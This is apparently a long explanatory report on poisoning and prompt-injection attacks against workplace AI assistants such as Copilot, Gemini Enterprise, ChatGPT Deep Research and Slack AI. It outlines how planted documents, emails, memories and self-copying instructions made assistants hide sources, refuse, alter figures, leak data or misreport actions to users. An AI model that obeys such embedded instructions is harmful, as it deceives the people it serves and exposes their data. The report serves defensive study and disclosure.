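*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, September 2026) takes the idea of a false update further. Its passages present the old answer as once correct, describe an invented event that changed it, and attribute the new answer to several authorities. The attack succeeded 61 to 91 per cent of the time across four small models and three question sets, with a second model judging whether each response adopted the false claim. It matched or beat CorruptRAG, PoisonedRAG and another earlier attack in all 12 combinations of model and question set, with each attack limited to one passage per question.

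The highest figures, 86 to 91 per cent on Natural Questions, come from a test in which planted text was easy to retrieve. The full collection has about 2.7 million passages, but the index in this test held only 115 to 127 genuine passages and 100 planted ones. Few genuine passages could compete with the planted text, and almost half of what the model received had been planted for one of the test questions.

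The MS MARCO test was harder, with 9,139 genuine passages in the index. A planted passage reached the top five for only 66 per cent of the questions, yet the attack succeeded on 61 to 63 per cent. Once these small models received a planted passage, the attack therefore succeeded at least about 92 per cent of the time (0.61 / 0.66). Most of the failures occurred because the search did not return a planted passage in the top five.

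In this study, planted passages also often ranked first without persuading the model. On Natural Questions, the top result was a planted passage for 90 per cent of questions under PoisonedRAG and for only 47 per cent under ToxicRAG, but PoisonedRAG succeeded at most 46 per cent of the time. A false memo can succeed without ranking first if it is the most convincing of the five retrieved passages.

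Lu and colleagues ran each test once, and their results vary considerably between runs. With Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, the main test gave 88 per cent, while a later test with nominally the same settings gave 71. This variation makes their attack's lead over earlier ones uncertain, because the lead was never more than 11 points. The models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the results show little about the larger models used in workplace assistants.

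### From Wikipedia to company files

Nearly all of these experiments use questions about public facts. Two of the things that protected the models would often be missing in a company.

Korn notes that GPT-5-mini probably learned many of the answers in training, so some of its correct answers under attack may come from memory rather than from the retrieved passages. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of earlier tests of conflicting documents, because a model that already knows the fact can answer correctly without weighing the documents. No model learned a private firm's hotel limit in training, so an assistant can't check the false memo against its memory.

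The other is agreement among sources. Wikipedia often repeats a fact in several articles, so an agent that searches again can find it elsewhere. The true hotel limit may appear in only one memo from the finance department. Further searches would then find only that memo and the false one, which gives defences that compare sources little to compare. If the search misses the true memo, or the employee isn't allowed to open it, the assistant sees only the false one. The false memo also reaches the top-k more easily when there are few genuine documents on the subject.

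A planted document may mislead a model without contradicting any genuine document. Dahal and Xiong describe an attack in which the false answer appears only when the model combines a planted passage with a genuine one. For example, a real travel policy might set one limit for ordinary cities and a higher one for expensive cities, and a planted note might list Berlin among the expensive ones. The model would then quote the genuine policy but give the wrong limit for Berlin, and comparing the note with the policy would reveal no conflict.

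Other differences make a company harder to attack. In these experiments the attacker knows the target question and, in most of them, the correct answer. Xu and colleagues class both PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG as attacks on questions known in advance. An outsider may not know what employees ask or what the true limit is. A colleague would know both, and some questions are easy to predict. Small changes in a question's wording offer little protection. When Chang and colleagues rephrased the questions, the planted text's retrieval rate fell by less than 10 per cent in most collections.

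Real systems also process documents before indexing them. *Confundo* (2026), another attack study, found that earlier attacks worked well only when the planted text was short enough to avoid this step. If the system cuts a long memo into passages, the words that match the question may end up in one passage and the false limit in another. Commercial products also rank documents by more than their similarity to the question. When RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested Copilot, a false document alone failed.

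Thornton reports a small test on real business documents, 156,777 pages of public technical documentation from a network security company. Planted documents written for a different collection did not reach the top results in any of three attempts. Documents tuned with the system's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three. The first set matched neither the company's vocabulary nor its embedding model, and either mismatch could explain the failures. Three attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, but the contrast suggests that inside knowledge helps an attacker a lot.

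Researchers rarely have real company files to work with. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) uses about 512,000 artificial company documents because, according to the paper, nobody can release a real collection of comparable size and variety without breaching confidentiality. *WinSyn* (2026) also generates artificial workplace records, and assistants have to piece together the answer from partial, scattered and sometimes conflicting evidence. Both were built to measure how well assistants search and answer, not how they cope with an attacker.

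The closest match to the hotel example is DRQA, a test that Li and colleagues built around 568 invented facts about fictional companies in retail, healthcare and electric vehicles. One question is how much a supermarket chain has reduced its food waste. The model receives emails, chats and reports, only one of which supports the correct answer. The others are false, outdated or irrelevant. Because the company is fictional, the model can't have learned the answer in training.

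DRQA gives the documents directly to the model, so it tests whether the model believes them without testing retrieval. Its false documents are also milder than an attacker's would be. To make them realistic, Li and colleagues added hedges such as "pretty sure" and "preliminary findings", which a careful reader might take as a warning. CorruptRAG and ToxicRAG instead present the false answer as the confirmed one. But DRQA is harder than a workplace in one respect, because the model sees a document's date and format only if the text mentions them, while the index behind Copilot can supply at least a title and an author.

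## Instructions hidden in shared documents, and how they spread

In 2024, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin and the security company Symmetry Systems tested a false sales report on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The report did little harm at first, because Copilot showed the false figures next to the true ones and named each report's author. After the researchers added a sentence or two of instructions to the false report, Copilot's answer no longer included the true one.

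RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested Copilot in their study ConfusedPilot, which they last revised in October 2024. Copilot has changed a great deal since then, so the results may not describe the current product. They still matter because the tests ran on a commercial assistant with its ordinary safeguards in place, while most experiments with Wikipedia passages used systems that the researchers had built themselves.

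### The attack that failed

The attacker in the study is an employee with no special rights who can save a document on the company's SharePoint drive and share it with colleagues. The attacker doesn't tamper with the model, type into anyone else's chat or break into the software.

The paper uses a fictional company that sells fleece jackets. Alice, a regional sales manager, writes a report giving fourth-quarter revenue of $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million in three regions. All three figures are up on the previous quarter, and she recommends expanding. Eve, who works in Alice's division, writes a false report in which the figures are $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million, all down, and the company is closing its sales operations in those regions. Bob, the sales director, then asks Copilot how the jackets are selling.

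Copilot summarised both reports, attributed each to its author and gave links. Bob would probably suspect that one of them was wrong, and Eve would have to explain the discrepancy. RoyChowdhury and colleagues concluded that a false document alone was not enough to mislead Bob.

That conclusion rests on one printed exchange, and it depends on the kind of answer Copilot gave. A summary of several documents can mention that they disagree, but a one-line answer to a question about a hotel limit may give only one number. Korn's plain false passages often succeeded on that kind of question.

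The printed answers also combine Eve's downward trends with Alice's dollar amounts, and the paper doesn't explain why. Copilot may have blended the two reports, or the researchers may have made mistakes when retyping the answers. The general pattern is clear enough, but the exact wording of the answers is weak evidence.

### What the added instructions changed

Eve's next versions contained the same false figures and extra text addressed to the assistant. The table paraphrases that text and gives Copilot's response to Bob.

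| What the added text claimed or asked | Copilot's answer | What Bob could check |
|---|---|---|
| The report outranks all others, which the assistant should not cite | The false trends only | A link to the false report, with Eve's name |
| The report outranks all others, and privacy rules forbid citing it | The false trends only | Nothing, because the answer had no link or author |
| The same, and the report is confidential | A refusal on grounds of security policy | Nothing, unless Bob searched by hand |

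In the first attack, both reports still reached the model, according to RoyChowdhury and colleagues. The extra text therefore changed how the model used the two reports, which corresponds to the second probability in the formula for a successful attack, and didn't help the false report in the search. The text worked at the beginning, middle or end of the report.

The researchers worded this attack in three ways, claiming that the report had priority, that its data were correct, or that it was the most recent. Each version also included an instruction to the assistant not to use other documents, so all three combined instructions with false content.

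Eve's name was still a weak point in the first attack, because Bob could follow the link and ask why a saleswoman had written the regional report. The second attack removed that clue. Bob might then assume the answer came from Copilot's own knowledge, or he might reject any answer without a source, which would make Copilot useless to him on this subject.

The third attack used Copilot's protection of confidential material against the company. Copilot withheld Alice's report along with Eve's, although nobody had marked Alice's as confidential. RoyChowdhury and colleagues suggest that Copilot's content filter may have reacted to the claim of confidentiality, or that the model may have applied the claim to everything in its prompt. They couldn't tell which was right because they couldn't see inside Copilot. Either way, stricter protection of confidential material could make it easier for an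 attacker to stop an assistant from sharing other information.

None of the added text mentioned jackets or sales, so an attacker could reuse the same few sentences in a false hotel memo or a false price list. PoisonedRAG, by contrast, generates new text for each target question.

Stopping the model from following any instruction in a retrieved document would be a simple remedy, but RoyChowdhury and colleagues point out that it would also break legitimate uses. For example, someone might ask Copilot to summarise last season's sales using the company's guide to writing summaries, and Copilot would have to follow the guide. A travel policy also contains instructions, such as which rate to apply to long stays. The assistant has to decide which instructions the user wants it to follow, and it may not be able to tell from the text alone.

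### How long the attacks took to work

The researchers measured how soon each attack changed Copilot's answers. They filled a SharePoint drive with documents generated from HotpotQA, the public question set that Dahal and Xiong also used, then asked Copilot the same question repeatedly until the answer changed. The number of legitimate documents on the subject ranged from 100 to 500, and the attackers added either 1 or 10 per cent as many malicious ones.

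| Honest documents | Malicious documents | True report ignored | Citation removed | Refusal to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 74 s | 213 s | 284 s |
| 100 | 10 | 84 s | 262 s | 374 s |
| 500 | 5 | 336 s | 623 s | 672 s |
| 500 | 50 | 406 s | 687 s | 712 s |

Even the slowest attack took effect in under 12 minutes. The delay grew mainly with the number of legitimate documents, which RoyChowdhury and colleagues attribute to the time Copilot needed to index and retrieve them. Planting more malicious documents also slowed the attack, so an attacker who wanted quick results would have had no reason to plant more than a few.

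When the first attack was already working, the others took effect much faster. The citation disappeared after 38 to 107 seconds, and Copilot began refusing after 57 to 138 seconds.

In a further test, Eve could open only 250 of the 500 honest documents. The first attack still worked, but the delay was about four minutes longer, rising from 336 to 587 seconds with five malicious documents and from 406 to 615 seconds with 50. The reason isn't obvious, because Copilot searches with Bob's permissions, so Eve's reading rights shouldn't affect his results. The paper doesn't explain the increase. It also gives each delay as a single number with no measure of spread, so chance differences in when Copilot updated its index may account for some of the gap.

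The researchers kept asking until the answer changed, so these figures measure how long that took. They show that the attack could work, but not how often a colleague asking once would get the false answer. The times may also no longer apply, because Microsoft now documents a daily schedule for indexing new shared files.

### After the attacker deletes the document

Eve could also delete her report before anyone looked for it. Copilot kept using the deleted report for about 42 seconds, and the link in its answer led to an error page. When Eve removed only the false passage and left the document in place, the passage kept affecting Copilot's answers for about 74 seconds. Copilot could also write a new document from the removed passage for about 39 seconds, but not when Eve deleted the whole file.

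In the same kind of test, a confidential document with no malicious content remained available for longer, about 164 seconds after it was deleted. This is a leak rather than poisoning, but delays in updating the index cause both.

A 42-second window is of little use to an attacker unless Bob happens to ask during it. The window can be far longer in other systems. For example, a copying connector in Gemini Enterprise detects deletions only once a week. Once the index registers the deletion, though, the assistant can no longer draw on the report directly. The attack can then continue only if something else, such as another document or the assistant's own memory, has preserved the report's contents.

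### When a colleague makes the copy

The simplest way for the false figures to survive is for Bob to use them. Suppose he puts Copilot's answer into a plan for next year and saves the plan on the shared drive. Even if Eve then deletes her report, the plan Bob wrote in good faith still contains the false figures, and Copilot can retrieve it for the next person who asks about jackets.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a cascading attack. They report chaining two of their attacks, first suppressing the true report and then using the deleted document, but they don't measure how far the false figures would spread through a real company.

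Bob's plan repeats the false figures from Eve's report but probably not the instructions, so Copilot might again show Alice's figures next to the false ones. But the false figures now come from a sales director instead of a junior employee, so an assistant that ranks documents by their authors' authority could rank Bob's plan above Alice's report.

### Instructions that copy themselves

The attack would weaken less if the instructions were copied along with the figures. A program that copies itself from one machine to another is called a worm, and researchers showed in 2024 that a prompt could behave in much the same way. Their worm, Morris II, spread among email assistants built on generative AI by getting them to reproduce the prompt in their output.

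In July 2026, the Norwegian data scientist Håkon Måløy published a version that spreads through Word documents. En Klype Salt's *Context Collapse, Part 3* (2026), a post on Måløy's blog, describes the attack in Microsoft Copilot for Word as follows:

1. An employee drafting a financial report downloads a market analysis from a website that the employee trusts. An attacker has broken into the site and hidden instructions in the analysis.
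2. The employee gives Copilot the analysis as source material for the report.
3. Copilot takes the hidden instructions for part of the employee's request. It changes the company's own figures in the report and copies the instructions into it.
4. The employee saves the report and shares it with colleagues.
5. A colleague uses the report as a source for another document, and Copilot repeats the third step there.

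By the fifth step, the attack no longer depends on the website or the original analysis. Even if the company deleted the analysis from all its computers, the reports would still contain the instructions.

The employee sees nothing unusual in the analysis because the instructions are in white text on a white page. According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure*, Word discards the text's colour and size before passing it to the model, so Copilot receives the hidden text in the same form as the rest. Constantin adds that the instructions can make Copilot halve the numbers in a financial report.

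Måløy's instructions reach the model when an employee picks the document containing them as a source. Chang and colleagues relied on a search engine instead, and had to tune their hostile text to rank in the top five results. Last quarter's report is an obvious source for this quarter's, so an office that often reuses its reports would spread Måløy's instructions without any tuning.

Whether this counts as poisoning depends on the document. The downloaded analysis may never have been in the knowledge base, in which case it is like a web page whose text an employee pastes into the assistant. The finished report, however, sits on the shared drive, where other people's assistants can find it, and contains text that an attacker wrote to change those people's documents. Its named author is an employee whose only mistake was trusting a website.

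### When a self-copying document keeps spreading

Whether such an attack spreads or dies out depends on how often people reuse the documents and how reliably the instructions copy themselves. The arithmetic is the same as for an infectious disease. Let r be the average number of new documents that people write with Copilot from one infected document, and c the chance that the instructions survive into each of them. The average number of new infected documents per infected document is then:

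R = r × c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that colleagues use each report as a source for three others and that the instructions survive half the time. R is then 1.5. One infected report leads on average to 1.5 others in the first round, 2.25 in the second and about 7.6 in the fifth. After five rounds there are roughly 21 infected documents, including the original.

If Microsoft could reduce the chance of copying to one in five, R would fall to 0.6 and the outbreak would die out after an average of 2.5 documents, again counting the original. A mitigation can therefore stop the spread without blocking every attempt. But it must work against new wordings, because an attacker can try several and release only the one that copies well.

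### Two mitigations in 144 days

Måløy gave Microsoft the details, including videos and the exact prompts, almost five months before publishing. The two sides originally agreed on 90 days, then extended the period twice.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Måløy reports the attack to Microsoft |
| 31 March | Microsoft confirms the behavior and starts work on mitigations |
| 3 April | Microsoft releases the first mitigation, a new editing mode called Edit with Copilot |
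| 9 April | The original wording no longer works, but Måløy reproduces the attack in the new mode with a different task, altering financial figures |
| 8 June | Publication moves to 15 July at Microsoft's request |
| 14 July | Microsoft releases the second mitigation, an upgrade of the model to GPT-5.5 |
| 15 July | The attack works again, self-copying included, with GPT-5.6, the newest model available at the time |
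| 28 July | Måløy publishes the post |

The first mitigation stopped the prompts that Microsoft had received but not the method behind them. The second relied on a newer model being better at distinguishing a user's request from text in a document, and it didn't stop the method either. At publication, Måløy wrote that no robust mitigation existed for this class of attack and that customers couldn't fully fix the problem themselves. Microsoft doesn't appear to have announced a robust mitigation since.

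Måløy decided to publish anyway, describing the method but withholding the prompts, arguing that organisations can't guard against a risk they haven't heard of. A description also tells attackers that the method works, which is a real argument against publishing. But Microsoft had already tried twice to fix the problem, and the workflow at risk is an ordinary one. According to Constantin, Copilot had about 30 million paid seats at the time.

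The post advises customers to treat documents from outside as untrusted, to review any attachment before Copilot uses it, and to check what Copilot has written before sharing it. The last check is the most useful, because an employee who knows the company's revenue may notice if the reported figure is half what it should be. Reading the attachment helps less, since the instructions are invisible on the page. It's unclear how consistently people would check reports from their own colleagues, which spread the attack after the first step.

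### Saved memory

Many assistants now have a memory, a store of facts and preferences that carries over from one conversation to the next. If a user asks for short answers or mentions a project, the assistant may save a note and use it weeks later. Microsoft 365 Copilot lists these notes in its settings, where the user can delete them. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into this store, and the assistant then treats it as if it came from the user.

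An attacker can poison an assistant's memory through a document or email that contains an instruction to remember something. *DEF CON Copirate 365 talk*, from the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes an indirect prompt injection that wrote false memories into Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack could plant an instruction for Copilot to carry out later. Combined with a way to send data out, a single successful injection could leak emails and passwords from any future conversation. Microsoft patched the flaws in early 2026.

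The first part of Måløy's series also covered poisoning Copilot's memory. By the time Måløy published the third part, that attack had stopped working, but the one in Word still worked.

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reported another case, in which Varonis, the company behind SearchLeak, used malicious links and poisoned memory to get past Copilot's safeguards and extract sensitive data. Microsoft has fixed this chain of flaws too, but two mitigations failed against the Word attack. This may be partly because a product can restrict what enters its memory without restricting what its users write, whereas copying text from a source into a new document is a normal part of drafting.

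Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) explains that memory lets an attacker set up an attack in one conversation and benefit in another, instead of having to succeed within a single prompt. The system also usually saves memories in the background, without showing this in the chat, so the user has no obvious chance to object. By the time a memory affects an answer, the text that created it may be weeks old and unrelated to the question.

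TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a similar sequence outlined by the security company Forcepoint. An agent saves hidden text from a web page as a fact, then relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. Forcepoint presents this as a threat model, an analysis of what an attacker could do, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Companies that plant recommendations

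Marketers already use memory poisoning. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that companies were trying to make assistants remember them as trusted sources. Its researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts for this purpose from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries including finance, health and legal services. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products.

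Most of the prompts sat behind a button offering to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking it opens the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary, but also asks the assistant to remember the company as an authority on its subject or to favour it in future conversations. Some prompts also tried to save a whole paragraph of advertising. Website owners don't need any skill to set this up, because free software and ready-made plugins produce the buttons.

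In the hotel example, an employee reads an article on a hotel chain's website, clicks the button and gets a decent summary. A month later, they ask the assistant to suggest a hotel in Berlin, and it lists the chain first. The employee has no reason to connect the suggestion with the article, and searching the company's files for a planted document would find nothing.

Many of the websites have comment sections or forums, and Microsoft also warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site might extend that trust to whatever strangers post there. This is plausible, but the report doesn't demonstrate it.

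The evidence shows that companies try this, but not that it works. Microsoft counted prompts in links but didn't measure how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory or how many later answers changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behavior people had reported in Copilot. Still, 31 companies thought it worth doing, and Microsoft's count, which was based on email traffic, would miss buttons that people find while browsing.

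These prompts arrive in a link, as SearchLeak did, but they are closer to knowledge-base poisoning because a successful recommendation prompt leaves an item in the assistant's memory, while SearchLeak left nothing behind. The assistant uses the saved item when it answers, and the item is meant to change those answers in a way the user wouldn't accept. It therefore meets all three conditions if the assistant's memory counts as part of the knowledge base. The item normally affects only that user, though they may then repeat the recommendation in a document that everyone can search.

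### Compared with a false memo passed round an office

People forged memos and copied wrong figures between reports long before AI assistants existed. Much of what ConfusedPilot describes is the same thing happening faster. In 1990, an employee who wanted to mislead Bob could have left a false report on his desk, and Bob could have used its figures in a plan that remained after the report was gone.

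The failed attack is the closest equivalent of that forged report. In that case, Copilot probably protected Bob better than working from paper would have, because it found Alice's report and presented it alongside Eve's, which Bob might not have done on his own. This advantage disappeared when the false report also contained instructions. Those instructions could make Copilot leave Alice's report out of its answer, whereas a forged paper memo that claims to replace all others still leaves them on the reader's desk.

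People also have less chance to notice a suspicious instruction when an assistant reads the document for them. If Bob had opened Eve's second version himself, he would have seen a sentence asking that nobody reveal where the figures came from, and would surely have wondered why. Copilot acted on the sentence and left it out of the answer. Writing the instruction in white text makes this worse, because even a person who opens the document won't see it.

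The self-copying attack can do more than a false memo. A memo with a false hotel limit spreads only that error, and only if someone believes it. Måløy's instructions can change figures that appear nowhere in the infected source, in documents the attacker has never seen, and they pass to the next report even if nobody reads or believes them.

Word documents have carried self-copying attacks before, in the 1990s, when macro viruses spread through small programs embedded in them. Those programs were separate from the text, so Microsoft could eventually block them in files from the internet and still let people read the documents. Instructions to an assistant are ordinary sentences in the text, so they can't be blocked the same way. Word could refuse to pass white text to the assistant, but an attacker could write the same instructions in black and bury them on page 40.

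The Word attack is also harder to clean up than an ordinary forgery, where the company withdraws the memo and tells everyone who received it. Here, the company has to find every later report that contains the instructions and check the altered figures, which may differ between reports. Those reports carry the names of employees who were themselves misled, so finding out who wrote one doesn't lead to the attacker.

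A poisoned memory is stored in a user's assistant, not in the shared files, so someone has to check each user's assistant to find it. Investigators would want to know which email or document created it, but an assistant that saves memories automatically may not log that. Embrace The Red lists the lack of such logs among the main lessons of its attack on Copilot.

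## Guests, external sharing and inbound email

The attacker in the ConfusedPilot tests was an employee with an account on the company's SharePoint drive. Many outsiders can reach an assistant without such an account, because a mailbox accepts text from almost anyone who knows its address. Restricting who can read an item doesn't prevent poisoning, which depends on who can write one.

### Who can influence an answer

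An assistant searches several places on an employee's behalf, such as a mailbox, a calendar, shared folders and connected services. Call these places C(u) for the employee u, and let W(c) be everyone who can add or change content in a place c. The people who can influence that employee's answers are then:

I(u) = ⋃ W(c), for every c in C(u)

The symbol ⋃ merges the groups of writers into one, so I(u) is everyone who can write to anything the assistant may retrieve for that employee. Permission trimming limits which places are in C(u), but not who can write in them.

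The colleague who checks expense claims asks the assistant about the Berlin hotel limit. Three people in finance can edit the policy folder, and twelve employees and four guests from a travel agency can edit a shared project site. If nobody belongs to both groups, 19 people could plant a false memo. If the assistant also reads the colleague's mailbox, that number has no upper limit, because people need no permission to send an email. Removing the colleague's access to the project site would exclude the 16 people who can edit it, but anyone could still send a false memo by email.

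Permission checks protect files, such as salary reviews, that their owners want to keep from the wrong people. A poisoner wants the employee to read the planted item and gives them permission by emailing or sharing it, so the assistant breaks no rule by retrieving it.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses the term "scope violation" for cases where text from an untrusted source makes the model use trusted data without the user's consent. This is an example of the confused deputy problem. Only employees could use the Copilot in Ravia's research, but an outsider could direct what it did with employees' data by sending an email.

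### Routes open to outsiders

The routes differ in what the outsider needs and in how much the employee has to do.

| Route | What the outsider needs | What the employee has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inbound email | The employee's address | Ask the assistant an ordinary question |
| Calendar invitation | The employee's address | The same |
| File shared from another organisation | The employee's address and a file-sharing account | The same, if the assistant searches files that others have shared |
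| Guest account on a shared site | An invitation that includes the right to add or edit files | The same |
| Public form or support ticket | A link to the form | The same, if the assistant searches the ticket system |
| Connected service | The right to write in that service | The same |
| Downloaded file | A website or message that persuades the employee to take the file | Save it where the assistant searches, or hand it to the assistant |

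Researchers call an attack zero-click when the victim doesn't have to open a message or follow a link. The victim only has to use the assistant for normal work, so training staff to avoid suspicious links doesn't help.

Guests who can edit the site are in much the same position as the employee in the ConfusedPilot tests, while guests who can only read it can't plant anything there. The travel agency's four guests also bring a risk from outside the company, because anyone who takes over one of their accounts can edit the site too.

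**Public forms** let strangers without an account add text to internal records. A customer types a complaint on a website, the support system stores it as a ticket, and an assistant connected to that system can retrieve it when an employee asks what customers are unhappy about.

**Connectors** can add many writers at once. If a firm connects its assistant to a wiki that it shares with a supplier, everyone at the supplier who can edit the wiki joins I(u) for every employee who can read it. The firm's administrators may not control who those people are.

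**Downloaded files** depend most on the employee, who has to choose the file. The self-copying attack on Word began this way.

### What outside content the main assistants have retrieved

Tests by security researchers show which outside content reached four of the main products. The products' defaults may have changed since those tests.

**Microsoft 365 Copilot** retrieved email from outside senders in both 2025 and 2026, including messages the employee had never opened. According to Ravia, the 2025 attack email could come from any sender, and Ravia knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. The risk from guests is harder to judge because none of the outside attacks described here used a guest account. Copilot checks only the reader's permissions, so a guest's file on an indexed site should be as easy to retrieve as an employee's. Excluding the site from the index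 would remove employees' files along with guests' files.

**Gemini Enterprise** retrieved outside email, calendar invitations and shared Google documents in 2025. The organisation decides in advance which sources the system may search. According to a report by the security company Noma, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, the system then has persistent access to those sources for every user's questions. An administrator's main decision is therefore whether to connect Gmail, Calendar or Drive at all. Connecting Gmail gives the system access to email from strangers as well as the sales team's correspondence.

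In 2024, Slack's assistant, then called Slack AI, searched public channels, including ones the employee had not joined. Public channels are open to members of the workspace, so posting in one requires an account. On 14 August 2024 the assistant also began reading uploaded files, so people without an account might reach it if an employee uploaded a file that came from them.

In 2025, ChatGPT retrieved email from outside senders when a user had connected Gmail to Deep Research, an agent that searches many sources to write a report. Without that connection, ChatGPT could not have read a hostile email in the user's inbox.

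An administrator can safely test whether the assistant uses content from outsiders. A guest saves a file containing an invented fact, such as a name for the office plant, on a shared site. An employee then asks the assistant for that name, ideally at least a day later so that the index has time to update. The same test works for an email from a private address or a document from another organisation's account. A correct answer proves that the assistant can use content from that source. A wrong answer doesn't rule this out, because a different question might still bring up the content.

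### EchoLeak

Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Its number in the public catalogue of software flaws is CVE-2025-32711. One email from any address could make Copilot send private data to an attacker, and the employee didn't have to open it. Ravia describes a chain in which each step got past a different safeguard:

1. The email passed Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections, a program that tries to detect hostile instructions before they reach the model. The instructions read as if they were meant for the human recipient and never mentioned AI.
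2. The employee asked Copilot a work question, and Copilot retrieved the email along with genuine material.
3. The model followed the instructions and put private data into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image automatically. The page allowed images only from approved sites, but one of these, a Microsoft Teams service, would fetch an outside address on request and so carried the data to the attacker.

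The email could also cause Copilot to omit it from the cited sources, much as the false sales report had in the ConfusedPilot tests.

The attacker could steal anything in the model's prompt at that moment, including earlier messages in the chat and any files or emails Copilot had retrieved. This leak is serious but narrower than copying a whole mailbox, because what the attacker received depended on what the employee was asking about.

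The attacker also had to get Copilot to retrieve the email. The researchers wrote one long email with many sections, each on a different workplace subject, because Ravia expected an email written for one likely question to match only questions close to it. A system that splits documents into passages would separate these sections, and each could match different questions. Ravia reports that Copilot then retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

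An attacker who wants data can also afford to wait. If each question has a chance p of retrieving the email, and the questions are independent, the chance of at least one retrieval in n questions is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the assistant has a 5 per cent chance of retrieving an email with planted instructions each time the employee asks a question. Over 50 questions, the chance that it retrieves the email at least once is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent. A false hotel memo, by contrast, has no effect until somebody asks about hotels. A low retrieval rate per question is therefore less reassuring for planted instructions than for false content. The employee can reduce the risk by deleting the email early, but would need a reason to do so.

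*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025), a blog post on Ravia's report, calls the attack an extended variant of one already seen in a dozen products. It attributes them all to a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to hostile text and a way to send data out. Inbound email exposes the assistant to hostile text. Blocking every way to send data out would stop the theft but not a false memo, which requires only that exposure.

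### ReLeak

The team behind EchoLeak found three more attacks on Copilot in the summer of 2026, by which time the network security company Cato Networks had bought Aim Security. Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, published them on 3 December. They begin as EchoLeak did, with an unread email that Copilot retrieves when the employee asks about something else. According to Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, they differ in how the data leaves:

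- **Images.** Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image. When the employee's browser loaded the image, Microsoft's Bing service fetched it and passed the data to the attacker's server.
- **Generated files.** Copilot saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link loaded with private data. The data left when Microsoft's background systems later processed the file.
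- **Code.** Copilot can run small programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no network connection. The researchers got around the isolation and sent the data straight to an outside server.

Microsoft fixed the code attack on 17 September, the generated-files attack on 11 November and the image attack on 15 November. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

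Two of the three exits used abilities beyond answering questions: writing files and running code. Each new ability gives Copilot another way to handle private data, which Microsoft has to secure separately. The image exit had a precedent in SearchLeak, which also carried data out through Bing, although the two attacks may have used different parts of the service.

All three attacks got in by almost the same route as EchoLeak, and Microsoft's protections against injected instructions again failed to block any of them. Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made". Cato sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the repeated success of the same route supports it.

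### GeminiJack and other attacks on Google's assistant

Noma found GeminiJack in June 2025. An attacker could put instructions in an email or calendar invitation sent to the victim, or in a Google document shared with them. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* reports that when an employee ran an ordinary search that brought up the planted item, Gemini also ran the attacker's search. It put the results into an image address, and the browser sent them to the attacker when it tried to load the image.

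GeminiJack could reach further than EchoLeak in one respect, because its planted text made Gemini run a new search across Gmail, Calendar, Docs and other connected sources for subjects the attacker chose. In Ravia's description of EchoLeak, the data was already in the model's prompt. Letting an assistant search repeatedly can improve its answers, but it can also let an attacker direct those searches.

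Google separated Vertex AI Search, the search product involved, from Gemini Enterprise, so the two no longer share a RAG system. In its report, Noma credits Google with addressing the underlying confusion between instructions and content. Outsiders can't easily assess this, because Google didn't disclose the technical details and Noma's research lead told SC Media that Noma didn't know which changes Google had made.

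A later case shows that the calendar remained a way to attack Google's assistant. In Hackread's *Google Gemini AI Tricked Into Leaking Calendar Data via Meeting Invites*, researchers at Miggo Security describe an invitation with hidden instructions. Gemini created a new meeting and pasted the user's private data into it, but told the user only that the time slot was free. Anyone able to see the new meeting could read the data. The attack needed no image or outside link, so the usual filters for suspicious web addresses would not have stopped it.

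Radware, another security company, found a similar email attack on ChatGPT. ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) explains that the email hid its instructions in tiny or white text, and that Deep Research followed them while working through the inbox. Products from three of the largest suppliers therefore had the same weakness within about a year, so it is unlikely to be the result of one company's mistake.

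### Slack AI

In PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection*, an attacker posts instructions in a public Slack channel, and the victim keeps confidential information in a private one. The demonstration used an API key, a code that lets software use a paid or protected service. When the victim asked Slack AI about the key, the assistant retrieved both messages and produced a link containing the key. If the victim clicked the link, the attacker received the key.

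The victim didn't have to be in the public channel, and the attacker never had access to the private one. Slack's read permissions worked correctly, since the victim was allowed to read the private message and any member could read the public one.

Salesforce, which owns Slack, stressed that the attack required narrow conditions. In a statement in Candid.Technology's *Slack AI vulnerable to prompt injection*, it said that the attacker needed an existing account in the same workspace, and that it had deployed a patch and had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data. Needing both an account and a user's click does limit the attack. But workspaces can have thousands of members, and PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI* notes that leaks through Slack had already affected companies such as Disney and Uber.

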